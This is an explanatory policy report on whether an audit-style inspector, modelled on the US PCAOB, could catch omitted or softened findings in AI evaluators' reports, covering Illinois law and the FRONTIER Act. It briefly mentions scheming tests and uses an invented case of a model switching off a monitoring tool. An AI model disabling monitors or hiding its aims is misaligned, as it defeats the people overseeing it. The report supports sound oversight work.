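# Inspecting AI evaluators' working papers on the model of audit regulation

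## How findings can drop out of AI evaluation reports, and why audit inspection is proposed as a check

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model, or checks a company's claims about the model's safety, and is not part of the company that built the model (the developer). Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users. The developer gives the evaluator access to the model, and the evaluation ends with a public report. Along the way the evaluator also produces plans, raw results, notes, drafts and correspondence, which accountants call working papers. Readers of the report rarely see much of this material, so they cannot tell whether the report leaves out a result in the working papers (an omitted finding) or states it more weakly than the evidence supports (a softened finding).

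Financial auditing has an institution to deal with a similar problem. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It reads the working papers of selected audits and publishes the deficiencies it finds. AI evaluators appear to have no such inspector, though researchers have proposed versions of one since 2022.

Such a body would have few evaluators to inspect. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research is best known for tests of scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Two governments run their own evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute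 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

### From contract to report

An evaluation starts with an agreement on which version of the model to test, which risks to examine, how many weeks to spend, and what the evaluator may publish afterwards. Brundage and colleagues describe these agreements as bespoke and confidential, and note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. At the end of 2025 most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

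An evaluation's scope limits what it can find. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and so could not see how earlier versions behaved inside the company. If a test was never run, the working papers contain no result that the report could have omitted or softened. They could show at most that the evaluator asked for the test and the developer refused.

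The evaluator then tests the model on a task, usually many times because its behaviour varies, and stores a transcript of each run containing the prompts, outputs, tool use and, where the developer allows it, the model's reasoning text. Staff or a second AI model then scores the transcripts. The evaluator drafts a report, the developer comments on the draft, and the evaluator publishes the report. An invented example shows how this process can weaken a finding without anyone lying.

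Suppose an evaluator runs a task 100 times, and in 6 of the runs the model switches off a monitoring tool. The team discards 20 runs that crashed partway, including two of the six, which leaves 4 in 80, or 5 per cent. The scorers then decide that the model had misread its instructions in three of the four, which leaves 1 in 80. The draft report mentions "a single instance". The developer's reviewers point out that the passage reveals how the monitoring works and ask the evaluator to cut it. The published report has one sentence on the subject, which states that the model showed no consistent tendency to interfere with oversight.

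Each decision has a respectable reason, since crashed runs are often worthless and models do misread instructions. But a reader can't identify the six from the final sentence, while someone with the run log (the complete list of runs started), the transcripts and the successive drafts could find them within a day or so.

Developer review has a legitimate purpose, though it attracts more suspicion than any other step. Evaluators make factual mistakes, and a careless paragraph can help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have set occasions for correcting errors and adding context. They also want evaluators to document the developer's comments and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers can see any objections and how the evaluator handled them.

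### What evaluators disclose about their terms

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. Each company could still redact or anonymise its non-public information, and could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of that information. METR noted a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments.

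Of these losses, a company's unreported withdrawal is the hardest for a reader to notice. METR names four participants and gives no indication that any company left, but its public report could have looked exactly the same if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn.

The terms for outside evaluators changed again in the autumn of 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still written under an arrangement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. The review reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the company's feedback led to minor changes but altered no conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team of six could publish its conclusions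 without a company veto. However, Anthropic kept the authority to require redaction of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

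Declared omissions are better than undeclared ones because readers know that something is missing and roughly what, but readers still have to trust that the evidence supports the conclusion. Only someone who can read both versions can tell whether a given redaction protected a trade secret or spared the company embarrassment. In September 2026 more than a hundred people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The signatories would allow redaction only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They also ask for full editorial control and protection against retaliation. They want conditions like these codified and enforced, but the letter does not name a body to enforce them.

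Evaluators do sometimes publish conclusions that are unwelcome to the developer. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It released an original and an updated version of the review, each with an appendix on how the two differed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

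The August report behind that second review also shows how a choice of phrase can affect what readers learn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public version described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The developer had softened its own text without making it false, and this came to light because an evaluator had read both versions. An inspector would similarly compare an evaluator's published report with its working papers.

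### A motive without a proven case

None of these accounts documents a proven case of a developer or an outside evaluator suppressing one of the evaluator's findings about a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Such a case may still exist. Developers sometimes do not name the evaluators they used, as Brundage and colleagues observe, and an evaluator under a strict confidentiality agreement could not disclose what it had left out. METR (2026) restricts knowledge of its work on unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it only by codename. This is a sensible guard against leaks, but it also means that few colleagues could notice a missing result.

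Dependence on access, by contrast, is well documented, largely by METR. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses significant free tokens, the units in which developers meter model use, and it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer grants access. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller judgement calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

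Dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary good editing, but an evaluator worried about being invited back would do the same. The published text looks the same either way, so the admission neither proves misconduct nor rules it out.

Contract terms may not be able to remove the pressure. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, cannot stop future access from being used as leverage over the current evaluation. In the earlier *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he objects to shared funders and to staff who have moved between AI companies, foundations and evaluators. Readers can use such ties to decide where to look, but the ties are not evidence of what any particular report left out.

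Evidence from other industries gives some indication of how strongly dependence affects inspections. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, cite a two-year randomised trial in which outside environmental checks were more accurate when a common fund, rather than the inspected firm, paid for them. Car owners are less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that fail their vehicles. Across nearly 17,000 checks of suppliers, monitors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. These findings apply only partly to AI, because they concern payment and familiarity, whereas METR depends on access. An average over thousands of inspections also cannot show that any particular one was biased. Still, the pattern appears in enough industries to justify a check that does not rely on the evaluator's integrity.

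### The audit regulator and the proposals to copy it

Accounting firms had been in a similar position, with far more money at stake. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Raji and colleagues recount that many observers think Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen had also audited, disclosed billions of dollars in false accounting. That summer Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets. According to NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), the PCAOB's legal duties are to register the accounting firms that audit listed companies, set auditing standards,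 inspect the firms, and investigate and sanction them.

In 2022, Raji and colleagues suggested borrowing from this model for algorithms used in tasks such as hiring, housing advertisements and policing. In one of their cases, HireVue, a vendor of automated job interviews, commissioned an outside check of its product. HireVue controlled the scope, ran all public communication of the results through its own channels, and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the report. Raji and colleagues warn that a vendor's right to review a report before publication can also compromise an outside check. They argue that the PCAOB's record supports creating an oversight board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate institution. The board would monitor those who check AI systems and determine the scope and standards of their work. It could also make them rotate between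 clients, discipline them, and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they examine. Raji and colleagues do not list reading working papers among the board's tasks.

Two years later the idea came up in public comments on AI accountability requested by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NTIA's summary of the suggestions included oversight boards similar to the PCAOB, which would train people who audit AI, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. One commenter, the accounting firm PwC, called financial reporting the "gold standard" for policymakers to look to, but the PCAOB inspects PwC, so the firm is not a disinterested source. NTIA describes inspection as one of the PCAOB's duties but does not list it among the ideas for AI, and the suggestion about boards does not mention working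 papers.

The proposal is most developed in the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, whose nearly fifty authors include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They write that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld", and they call on policymakers to create a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors". This nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could accredit evaluators, fine them, revoke their accreditation or refer serious violations for enforcement. To prevent industry capture, a significant share of its board would come from outside both AI and auditing. Several of the authors are asking for their own employers to be regulated, which counts in the proposal's favour, but this also gives them an interest in how the regulator is designed.

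Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to document their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for another evaluator or an oversight body to reproduce the approach and verify the results. They also grade evaluations into four levels of assurance. At the third level, an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the evaluation itself. That level requires engagements of several years and authority to examine anything in the company. In January 2026, they thought it might be ready in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. The two lower levels, which they recommend for the near term, do not include the right to inspect the evaluation itself, although the oversight body would inspect evaluators in general.

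They leave the question of how inspectors should work to further policy analysis. One method they mention is re-performance, in which a second evaluator with equivalent access repeats the work. In the invented case of the monitoring tool, a repeat would probably show that the model sometimes switches the tool off. Inspectors would need the original run log, scores and drafts to show that the first evaluator had also seen this and what happened to the finding.

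## How the US audit regulator inspects an accounting firm

Section 104 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires the PCAOB to run a continuing programme of inspections. The PCAOB's *Section 4. Inspections* sets out the accounting firms' duties and the deadlines, and its *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the inspectors' work step by step.

The regulator's inspectors examine audits of listed companies. In an audit, the company prepares its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm tests samples of the evidence supporting them. The firm gives a written opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly in all important respects. For larger companies, it also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, meaning the company's safeguards against errors and fraud in its accounts. Investors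 read the opinions but do not see the audit working papers.

### Registration and the inspection timetable

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can prepare a listed company's audit report or contribute substantially to one. More than 1,600 firms around the world have done so, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). In 2024 the PCAOB's staff inspected over 230 of them and reviewed more than 900 audits.

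The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if the firm issued audit reports for more than 100 listed companies in the previous year. Eleven firms were in this group at the end of 2020, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). (The Center is a policy organisation affiliated with the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body.) The PCAOB generally inspects firms with 100 or fewer listed clients at least once every three years. It can also order a special inspection into a particular issue, on its own initiative or at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

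Some foreign authorities have prevented the PCAOB from inspecting accounting firms on their territory. Congress responded by requiring the SEC to ban US trading in a company's securities if foreign authorities block inspection of its auditor for two consecutive years. The ban ends once the company shows that it has hired a firm that the PCAOB has been able to inspect. Companies therefore have their own reason to want an auditor whose files the PCAOB can inspect.

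### Working papers and interviews

The PCAOB notifies a firm before an inspection and asks it for information about its practice. The inspectors look at audits that the firm has already completed, so advance notice matters less than it otherwise would. They choose the audits mostly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say. They may pick an audit that is the subject of a lawsuit.

The PCAOB's Rule 4006 requires firms and their staff to cooperate with inspections. They must let inspectors see and copy any record in their possession, custody or control, and answer questions orally or in writing. In each audit, inspectors select certain areas, usually the more complex or risky ones, and review only the papers on those. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors examined revenue in 51 of them and inventory in 22.

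An experienced auditor with no connection to the job should be able to tell from the working papers who did what, when, and with what result. According to the Center for Audit Quality, inspectors mainly ask whether the firm followed the required procedures, whether it found important breaches of accounting rules in the accounts, and how it handled possible adjustments to the accounts. The last question is the most relevant to AI evaluation. An auditor who finds an error can ask the client to correct it, and an inspector can check in the file whether the client did so, whether the auditor dropped the point, and on what grounds.

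Inspectors also interview the people who did the audit. They generally review what the firm told the client's audit committee, the company directors who oversee the audit, and they may interview the committee's chair. In 2020 the PCAOB spoke to nearly 300 chairs. Otherwise inspectors have no contact with the client during an inspection. They cannot question its managers or examine its accounting records, and they work only from what the auditor retained and what the company has published. The PCAOB acknowledges that inspectors often cannot tell whether the company's accounts were wrong.

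Inspectors separately review the firm's quality control, meaning the policies and management meant to produce good audits. They may interview the firm's leaders, read a sample of partners' personnel files, and examine how the firm decides which clients to accept. They consider whether pay and promotion reward audit quality or reward marketing. They may also review an audit that the firm's internal reviewers have already checked and compare the results. A new quality-control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*).

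### From a written comment to a published report

An inspector who suspects a deficiency first discusses it with the firm and may look at further documents. This presumably resolves many apparent deficiencies, when somebody finds the missing test elsewhere in the file. If the doubt remains, the inspection team describes the matter on a comment form, and the firm can answer in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the matter in its report.

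The firm receives a draft of the whole report and has 30 days to respond, or longer if the PCAOB allows it. The PCAOB can then adopt the draft, revise it or continue the inspection. A majority of the PCAOB's board members must vote for the final version. The firm's response becomes part of the report, but the firm can ask the PCAOB to keep passages confidential.

This procedure hides some of the regulator's editing. The PCAOB routinely agrees to withhold any part of a response about a point it has removed from the draft or a mistake it has corrected. When the PCAOB (2026) published its report on PwC, it redacted the text of the firm's response, so readers cannot tell what PwC disputed or whether the PCAOB dropped or softened anything as a result. There are good reasons to let an inspected firm correct errors in private, and to let a developer review an AI evaluator's draft, but in both cases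 the public has to trust edits it cannot see.

A firm that responded to particular items in the draft and still disagrees with the final assessment has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The Act bars the usual ways of challenging the SEC's decision in court. According to the Center for Audit Quality, the PCAOB waits for the SEC to finish before publishing; if the firm does not ask for a review, the PCAOB posts the public portion on its website.

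The process is slow. Deloitte's 2025 inspection mostly concerned accounts for financial years that ended in 2024. The PCAOB dated its report 21 May 2026 and published it on 13 August, together with its reports on five other large firms. AI developers often replace a model in less time than that.

### The parts of an inspection report

| Part | What the PCAOB records there | What the public sees |
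|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it issued the audit report | A description of each deficiency, without the client's name |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | A description of each breach and the number of audits affected |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on independence from clients | Descriptions and numbers, with no client names |
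| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality-control system | Nothing, unless the firm fails to satisfy the PCAOB within 12 months |

Part I.A sorts audits by seriousness. Audits with incorrect opinions come first. In these, the inspection led to a correction of the accounts or of the opinion on internal control. Audits with several deficiencies come next, followed by audits with one. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), the previous year's inspection of that firm led one client to restate its accounts and the firm to reissue its audit report.

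The top category, incorrect opinions, is narrower than its name suggests. The inspection report on PwC lists none for 2025, yet one of the firm's clients, Issuer A, restated its accounts because it had wrongly classified some convertible debt as a long-term liability. The inspectors had criticised the audit of that debt, but the company reconsidered the classification for reasons unrelated to the inspection, so the report lists the audit under multiple deficiencies instead.

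Inspection reports have included Part I.B only since the 2019 inspections. In a speech the PCAOB published as *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a board member said the addition reversed an early decision about what reports should contain, and argued that other early decisions were worth reconsidering.

Much of Part I.C comes from the firms themselves. Deloitte reported 110 possible breaches over 12 months, involving 67 clients. In 21, a member of an audit team was connected to an investment in an audit client. Deloitte told the PCAOB that none had impaired its objectivity or, where another firm led the audit, the lead auditor's objectivity. The PCAOB warns against comparing firms on these numbers, since a high count may reflect a large firm or good internal monitoring. The rules behind Part I.C mostly concern money, jobs and services, so copying them for AI evaluators would leave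 out the dependence on model access that METR has described.

None of these entries is a legal judgment against the firm. Inspectors can refer a serious matter to the PCAOB's enforcement staff, who may bring a case before a hearing officer. The case can end in a fine or a ban from auditing listed companies, which can be appealed to the PCAOB's board, the SEC and the federal courts.

### What the law keeps confidential

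Inspection reports name the accounting firm but refer to its clients as Issuer A, Issuer B and so on. The PCAOB leaves out the industry if it would identify the company. An investor in one of these companies therefore cannot learn from the report that the company's audit was deficient. Section 105 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act makes the documents that the PCAOB prepares or receives for an inspection confidential and protects them from discovery in civil lawsuits.

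Public authorities see much more. The PCAOB sends its final report to the SEC and state regulators, along with the firm's response and any further inspectors' comments it considers appropriate. It also routinely gives the SEC information about named clients, including possible major errors in their accounts, according to the law firm Cooley's *PCAOB Issues Advice to Audit Committees about the PCAOB Inspection Process*.

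Criticisms of a firm's quality control get the strongest protection from disclosure. The firm has 12 months after the final report to show the PCAOB that it has fixed the problem. If it succeeds, that portion of Part II stays secret unless the firm publishes it. If it fails or makes no submission, the PCAOB publishes the criticism once any SEC review is over. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) expanded two earlier reports for this reason.

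The threat of publication gives firms a strong incentive to improve. The drawback is that investors may rely for a year or more on a firm whose weaknesses the regulator already knows, and may never learn of those weaknesses. The PCAOB can describe such problems in general reports at any time, but it cannot name the firms unless the information is already public.

### An untested report on customer discounts

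Inspectors placed three of the 64 Deloitte audits in Part I.A. One was the audit of Issuer B, a company in the materials sector that gave customers discounts and recorded revenue after subtracting them. Deloitte had identified a risk of fraud in the company's revenue. To check one of the discount programmes, its team used a report that the company had produced. The team did not test the report's accuracy or the company's controls over its accuracy.

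Suppose the company sold goods for $100 million at list prices and recorded $8 million in discounts, leaving revenue of $92 million. The company's report also gives $8 million in discounts, so the auditor finds no difference between the report and the accounts. If the company had really granted $12 million in discounts but left $4 million out of both the accounts and the report, true revenue would be $88 million, and the auditor would still find no difference. To detect the omission, the auditor needs to check the report against something else, such as customer contracts or records of payments received.

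Under the standard procedure, the inspectors would have found the discount report in the working papers, looked for a test of it, and asked the team whether one existed. The final report included the deficiency, so Deloitte's answers evidently did not satisfy the PCAOB. The regulator cited its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105. It also criticised the same audit because Deloitte had no reasonable basis for the assumptions in its estimate of how much customers would fail to pay.

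Deloitte gave its opinion without doing enough to find out whether Issuer B's discounts were correct. They may have been, and the PCAOB did not conclude that the company's revenue was wrong. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake if it based a conclusion about risk on a developer's count of security incidents without checking the count.

### Unsupported opinions and omitted findings

Issuer B's auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, whereas an AI evaluator that omits a finding has the evidence but doesn't report it. To find an unsupported opinion, inspectors have to start from the published conclusion and look for the evidence behind it, but to find an omission, they have to start from the results in the working papers and check whether each important one appears in the report.

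The invented case of the monitoring tool shows how much the direction matters. An inspector looking for evidence to support the report's reassuring sentence would find one instance in 80 valid runs, and might well accept the sentence. To find the other five instances, the inspector would have to open the 20 discarded runs and the three that the scorers had reclassified. A careful inspector might do this anyway, but testing whether the evidence is sufficient does not always require it.

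PCAOB inspectors sometimes find that an audit team had evidence it failed to use. PwC tested a sample of payments from customers whose contracts with a client, Issuer D, had been amended. In every item tested, the customer had paid before the amendment took effect. PwC did not evaluate whether the payments were for services under the amended contracts, and the PCAOB listed the audit in Part I.A.

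Part I.B contains closer parallels. In one audit, PwC identified a significant deficiency in the client's internal controls but did not report it in writing to the audit committee before issuing its audit report. The PCAOB (2026) found that KPMG, in one audit, had not made certain required communications to the audit committee about uncorrected errors in the accounts. In one audit, Ernst & Young did not give management a written account of all the control weaknesses it had identified. These omissions were from private communications with the client, so they only partly resemble an AI evaluator's silence towards the public.

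Other entries concern the published audit report, which must describe any critical audit matters (especially difficult or subjective points in the audit). In two PwC audits and one KPMG audit, the team did not consider certain matters when deciding what qualified. The PCAOB adds that this does not necessarily mean the published reports were incomplete. Another entry concerns a published KPMG report that described audit procedures the firm had not performed.

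The PCAOB also objects to some reassuring statements. In six Ernst & Young audits, five KPMG audits and one PwC audit, the firm told the audit committee in writing that it had identified no significant deficiencies in internal control. The PCAOB's standard does not permit this, because an audit of internal control is not designed to catch every weakness below the most serious level. A client could easily take "we identified none" to mean there were none. Readers of an AI evaluation could misread a sentence like "we found no evidence of deception" in the same way, particularly if the testing lasted only a few days.

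Inspectors can record these failures because PCAOB standards specify what an auditor must communicate, and to whom. An inspector of AI evaluators would need a comparable rule about which results a report must include. Without one, the inspector could show that a result was missing but could not call the omission a deficiency.

Several parts of the PCAOB's procedure would help inspectors search for omitted findings. The right to see and copy any record would cover run logs and successive drafts. A review of the evaluator's correspondence with the developer, like the PCAOB's review of messages to the audit committee, could show that the evaluator told the developer about a result and then left it out of its report. The evaluator would have to explain the omission in writing on the comment form.

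Other parts of the PCAOB's approach would work badly for AI evaluations. Inspectors who read only selected areas of an evaluation could miss a result that the evaluator had dropped from another area. They would also depend on the records the evaluator had kept. PCAOB inspectors can sometimes tell that a file is incomplete, as when they found relevant papers missing from the final file of one Ernst & Young audit, but a deleted transcript may leave no sign that it existed. The developer's records of how the evaluator used its model could reveal the missing run, but an inspector with only the PCAOB's powers would have no direct access to them.

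The PCAOB now plans to concentrate on firms' overall quality control instead of deficiencies in specific audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026). That approach would suit AI evaluators poorly if it replaced reading individual files. A quality-control review could establish that an evaluator has a rule for logging discarded runs, but inspectors would need to read the file of a particular evaluation to see whether staff followed the rule and what the discarded runs contained.

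## Who would inspect AI evaluators, and with what legal power

No US law appears to give anyone the same power over AI evaluators' files that the PCAOB has over accounting firms' files. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of large AI developers, and a bill in Congress would let federal officials see some assessors' records. Neither creates an inspection programme, although the bill contains several of the parts one would need.

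### The Illinois audit law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the largest models. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and safety disclosures. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result.

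The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. However, the developer may restrict note-taking, copying, and keeping or removing material, and may insist that the auditor read everything on its premises. These limits protect trade secrets and public safety, but they could leave the auditor with hardly any working papers. An auditor who read 300 transcripts on site might keep little more than a list of them, and an inspector could not reconstruct the work from that list.

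Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer's redactions still apply. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. No clause requires anyone to keep the auditor's notes.

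Work papers appear in the act only in a list of documents exempt from public-records requests. The exemption covers an auditor's materials, work papers and notes "to the extent such materials come into the possession" of the state. The legislature evidently expected that officials might receive these papers, but it gave them no right to demand them. The attorney general could perhaps obtain them in a lawsuit against a developer or under general investigative powers, but would need a reason to suspect a violation. Routine inspection can find problems that nobody suspects.

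The act sets penalties for developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but none for an auditor who leaves out a finding. Its protection against retaliation by developers covers employees who work on safety risks, but the wording suggests that this means the developer's own staff, not an evaluator's.

### The FRONTIER Act's path through Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan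 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, the policy director of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers, praised the "strong auditing provisions" but wanted improvements.

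*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month, and it does not appear to have become law by early December. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

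### Compliance auditors and IVOs

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside assessor. One, a compliance auditor, would check each year whether a developer had followed its own published framework. The audit requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The audit clauses closely resemble those in the Illinois act, including the developer's right to restrict note-taking and copying. The Commerce Department would receive the unredacted report, but the bill does not require the auditor to keep working papers or show them to anyone.

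Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. An IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, so it could find a developer's framework too weak even if the developer had followed it perfectly.

Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, wrote in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that the model is like a crash test of the product. The comparison overstates what the bill would require. An IVO would have to assess the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation using methods approved by the department, but it might mostly review the developer's tests instead of running many of its own.

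The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the department at the same time. The bill does not forbid showing drafts to the developer, but the developer would have no formal chance to change the final text before officials received it. The report would have to describe any material limits on the IVO's access. The IVO's lead official would sign a certificate that the report "is accurate and does not omit any material information".

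Several other clauses would help someone looking for omitted findings:

- The developer and the IVO would each keep the unredacted report and "materials supporting the report" for at least five years.
- Both would have to give these to the department and the US Attorney General on request.
- An IVO could not knowingly make a material omission in a report.
- The department could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding.

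In one respect, the bill would give officials more power than PCAOB inspectors, who cannot examine the client's own records. Officials could ask both the IVO and the developer for the same materials and compare them. If an IVO had deleted an awkward transcript, the developer might still have a copy.

### Where an omitted finding could escape

The phrase "supporting the report" may not cover results that contradict the report or that the IVO left out of it. Suppose an IVO had written the report on the invented monitoring tool, in which six sabotaged runs out of 100 became one out of 80. The IVO would have to keep the 80 runs behind its figure, but it could argue that it was free to delete the 20 it had discarded, two of which contained sabotage. The PCAOB's rule prevents this argument because it covers any record the firm holds.

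The ban on omissions would not necessarily apply either. It covers only material omissions that the IVO makes knowingly, and the bill does not define "material". The staff who discarded the crashed runs thought them worthless, so they did not knowingly hide anything. The certificate has no knowledge requirement, so it would be easier to prove wrong, but officials would still have to show that the missing runs were material.

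An IVO that broke these rules would face few penalties short of losing its licence. The bill's fines of up to $1 million a day apply only to developers, and don't cover failure to keep or hand over supporting materials. The Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance, though the clause allowing this is under the heading of developers' violations. A knowingly false certificate might also break the general federal law against lying to the government.

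By contrast, the department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it found that the IVO had failed to comply with its obligations, which would be a severe penalty for a minor failure. If only three or four IVOs had licences, and developers were legally obliged to hire one, officials would probably avoid making such a finding. The bill lets the department write rules on corrective action, which could provide a milder response.

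An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This defence would give IVOs a reason to report worrying results. However, the bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

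Unlike the PCAOB model, the bill does not require inspections at regular intervals. Officials could request supporting materials, but they could also go for years without doing so. The department would not have to select particular assessments for review, or record or publish deficiencies in an IVO's work. Assessment reports and supporting materials held by the department would be exempt from public-records requests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the IVO market, including how independent IVOs were, but it would not have to examine individual files.

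The department could fill some of these gaps, because the bill lets it make any rules reasonably necessary for overseeing IVOs. It could define "supporting" broadly and set up annual inspections. But it would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire an IVO would begin up to a year after it licensed the first one able to take on a client. Even if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the deadline for hiring one would probably fall in mid-2028 or later.

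### Evaluators that developers hire voluntarily

METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations work under agreements that no law requires, so most of these provisions would not apply to them. A developer would have to disclose how far it had used third parties to assess a new model, but the evaluator would not have to let inspectors see its files.

| | Illinois auditor | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act IVO | Voluntary evaluator |
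|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Required from 2028 | Proposed | Proposed | Working now |
| Main question | Did the developer comply with the act? | Did it follow its framework? | Are its safeguards adequate? | Whatever the contract specifies |
| Duty to keep supporting records | None | None | Five years | Depends on the contract |
| What officials could demand | Redacted report | The report | Report and supporting materials | Nothing under these laws |
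| Stated penalty for an assessor's omission | None | None | Loss of licence | None |

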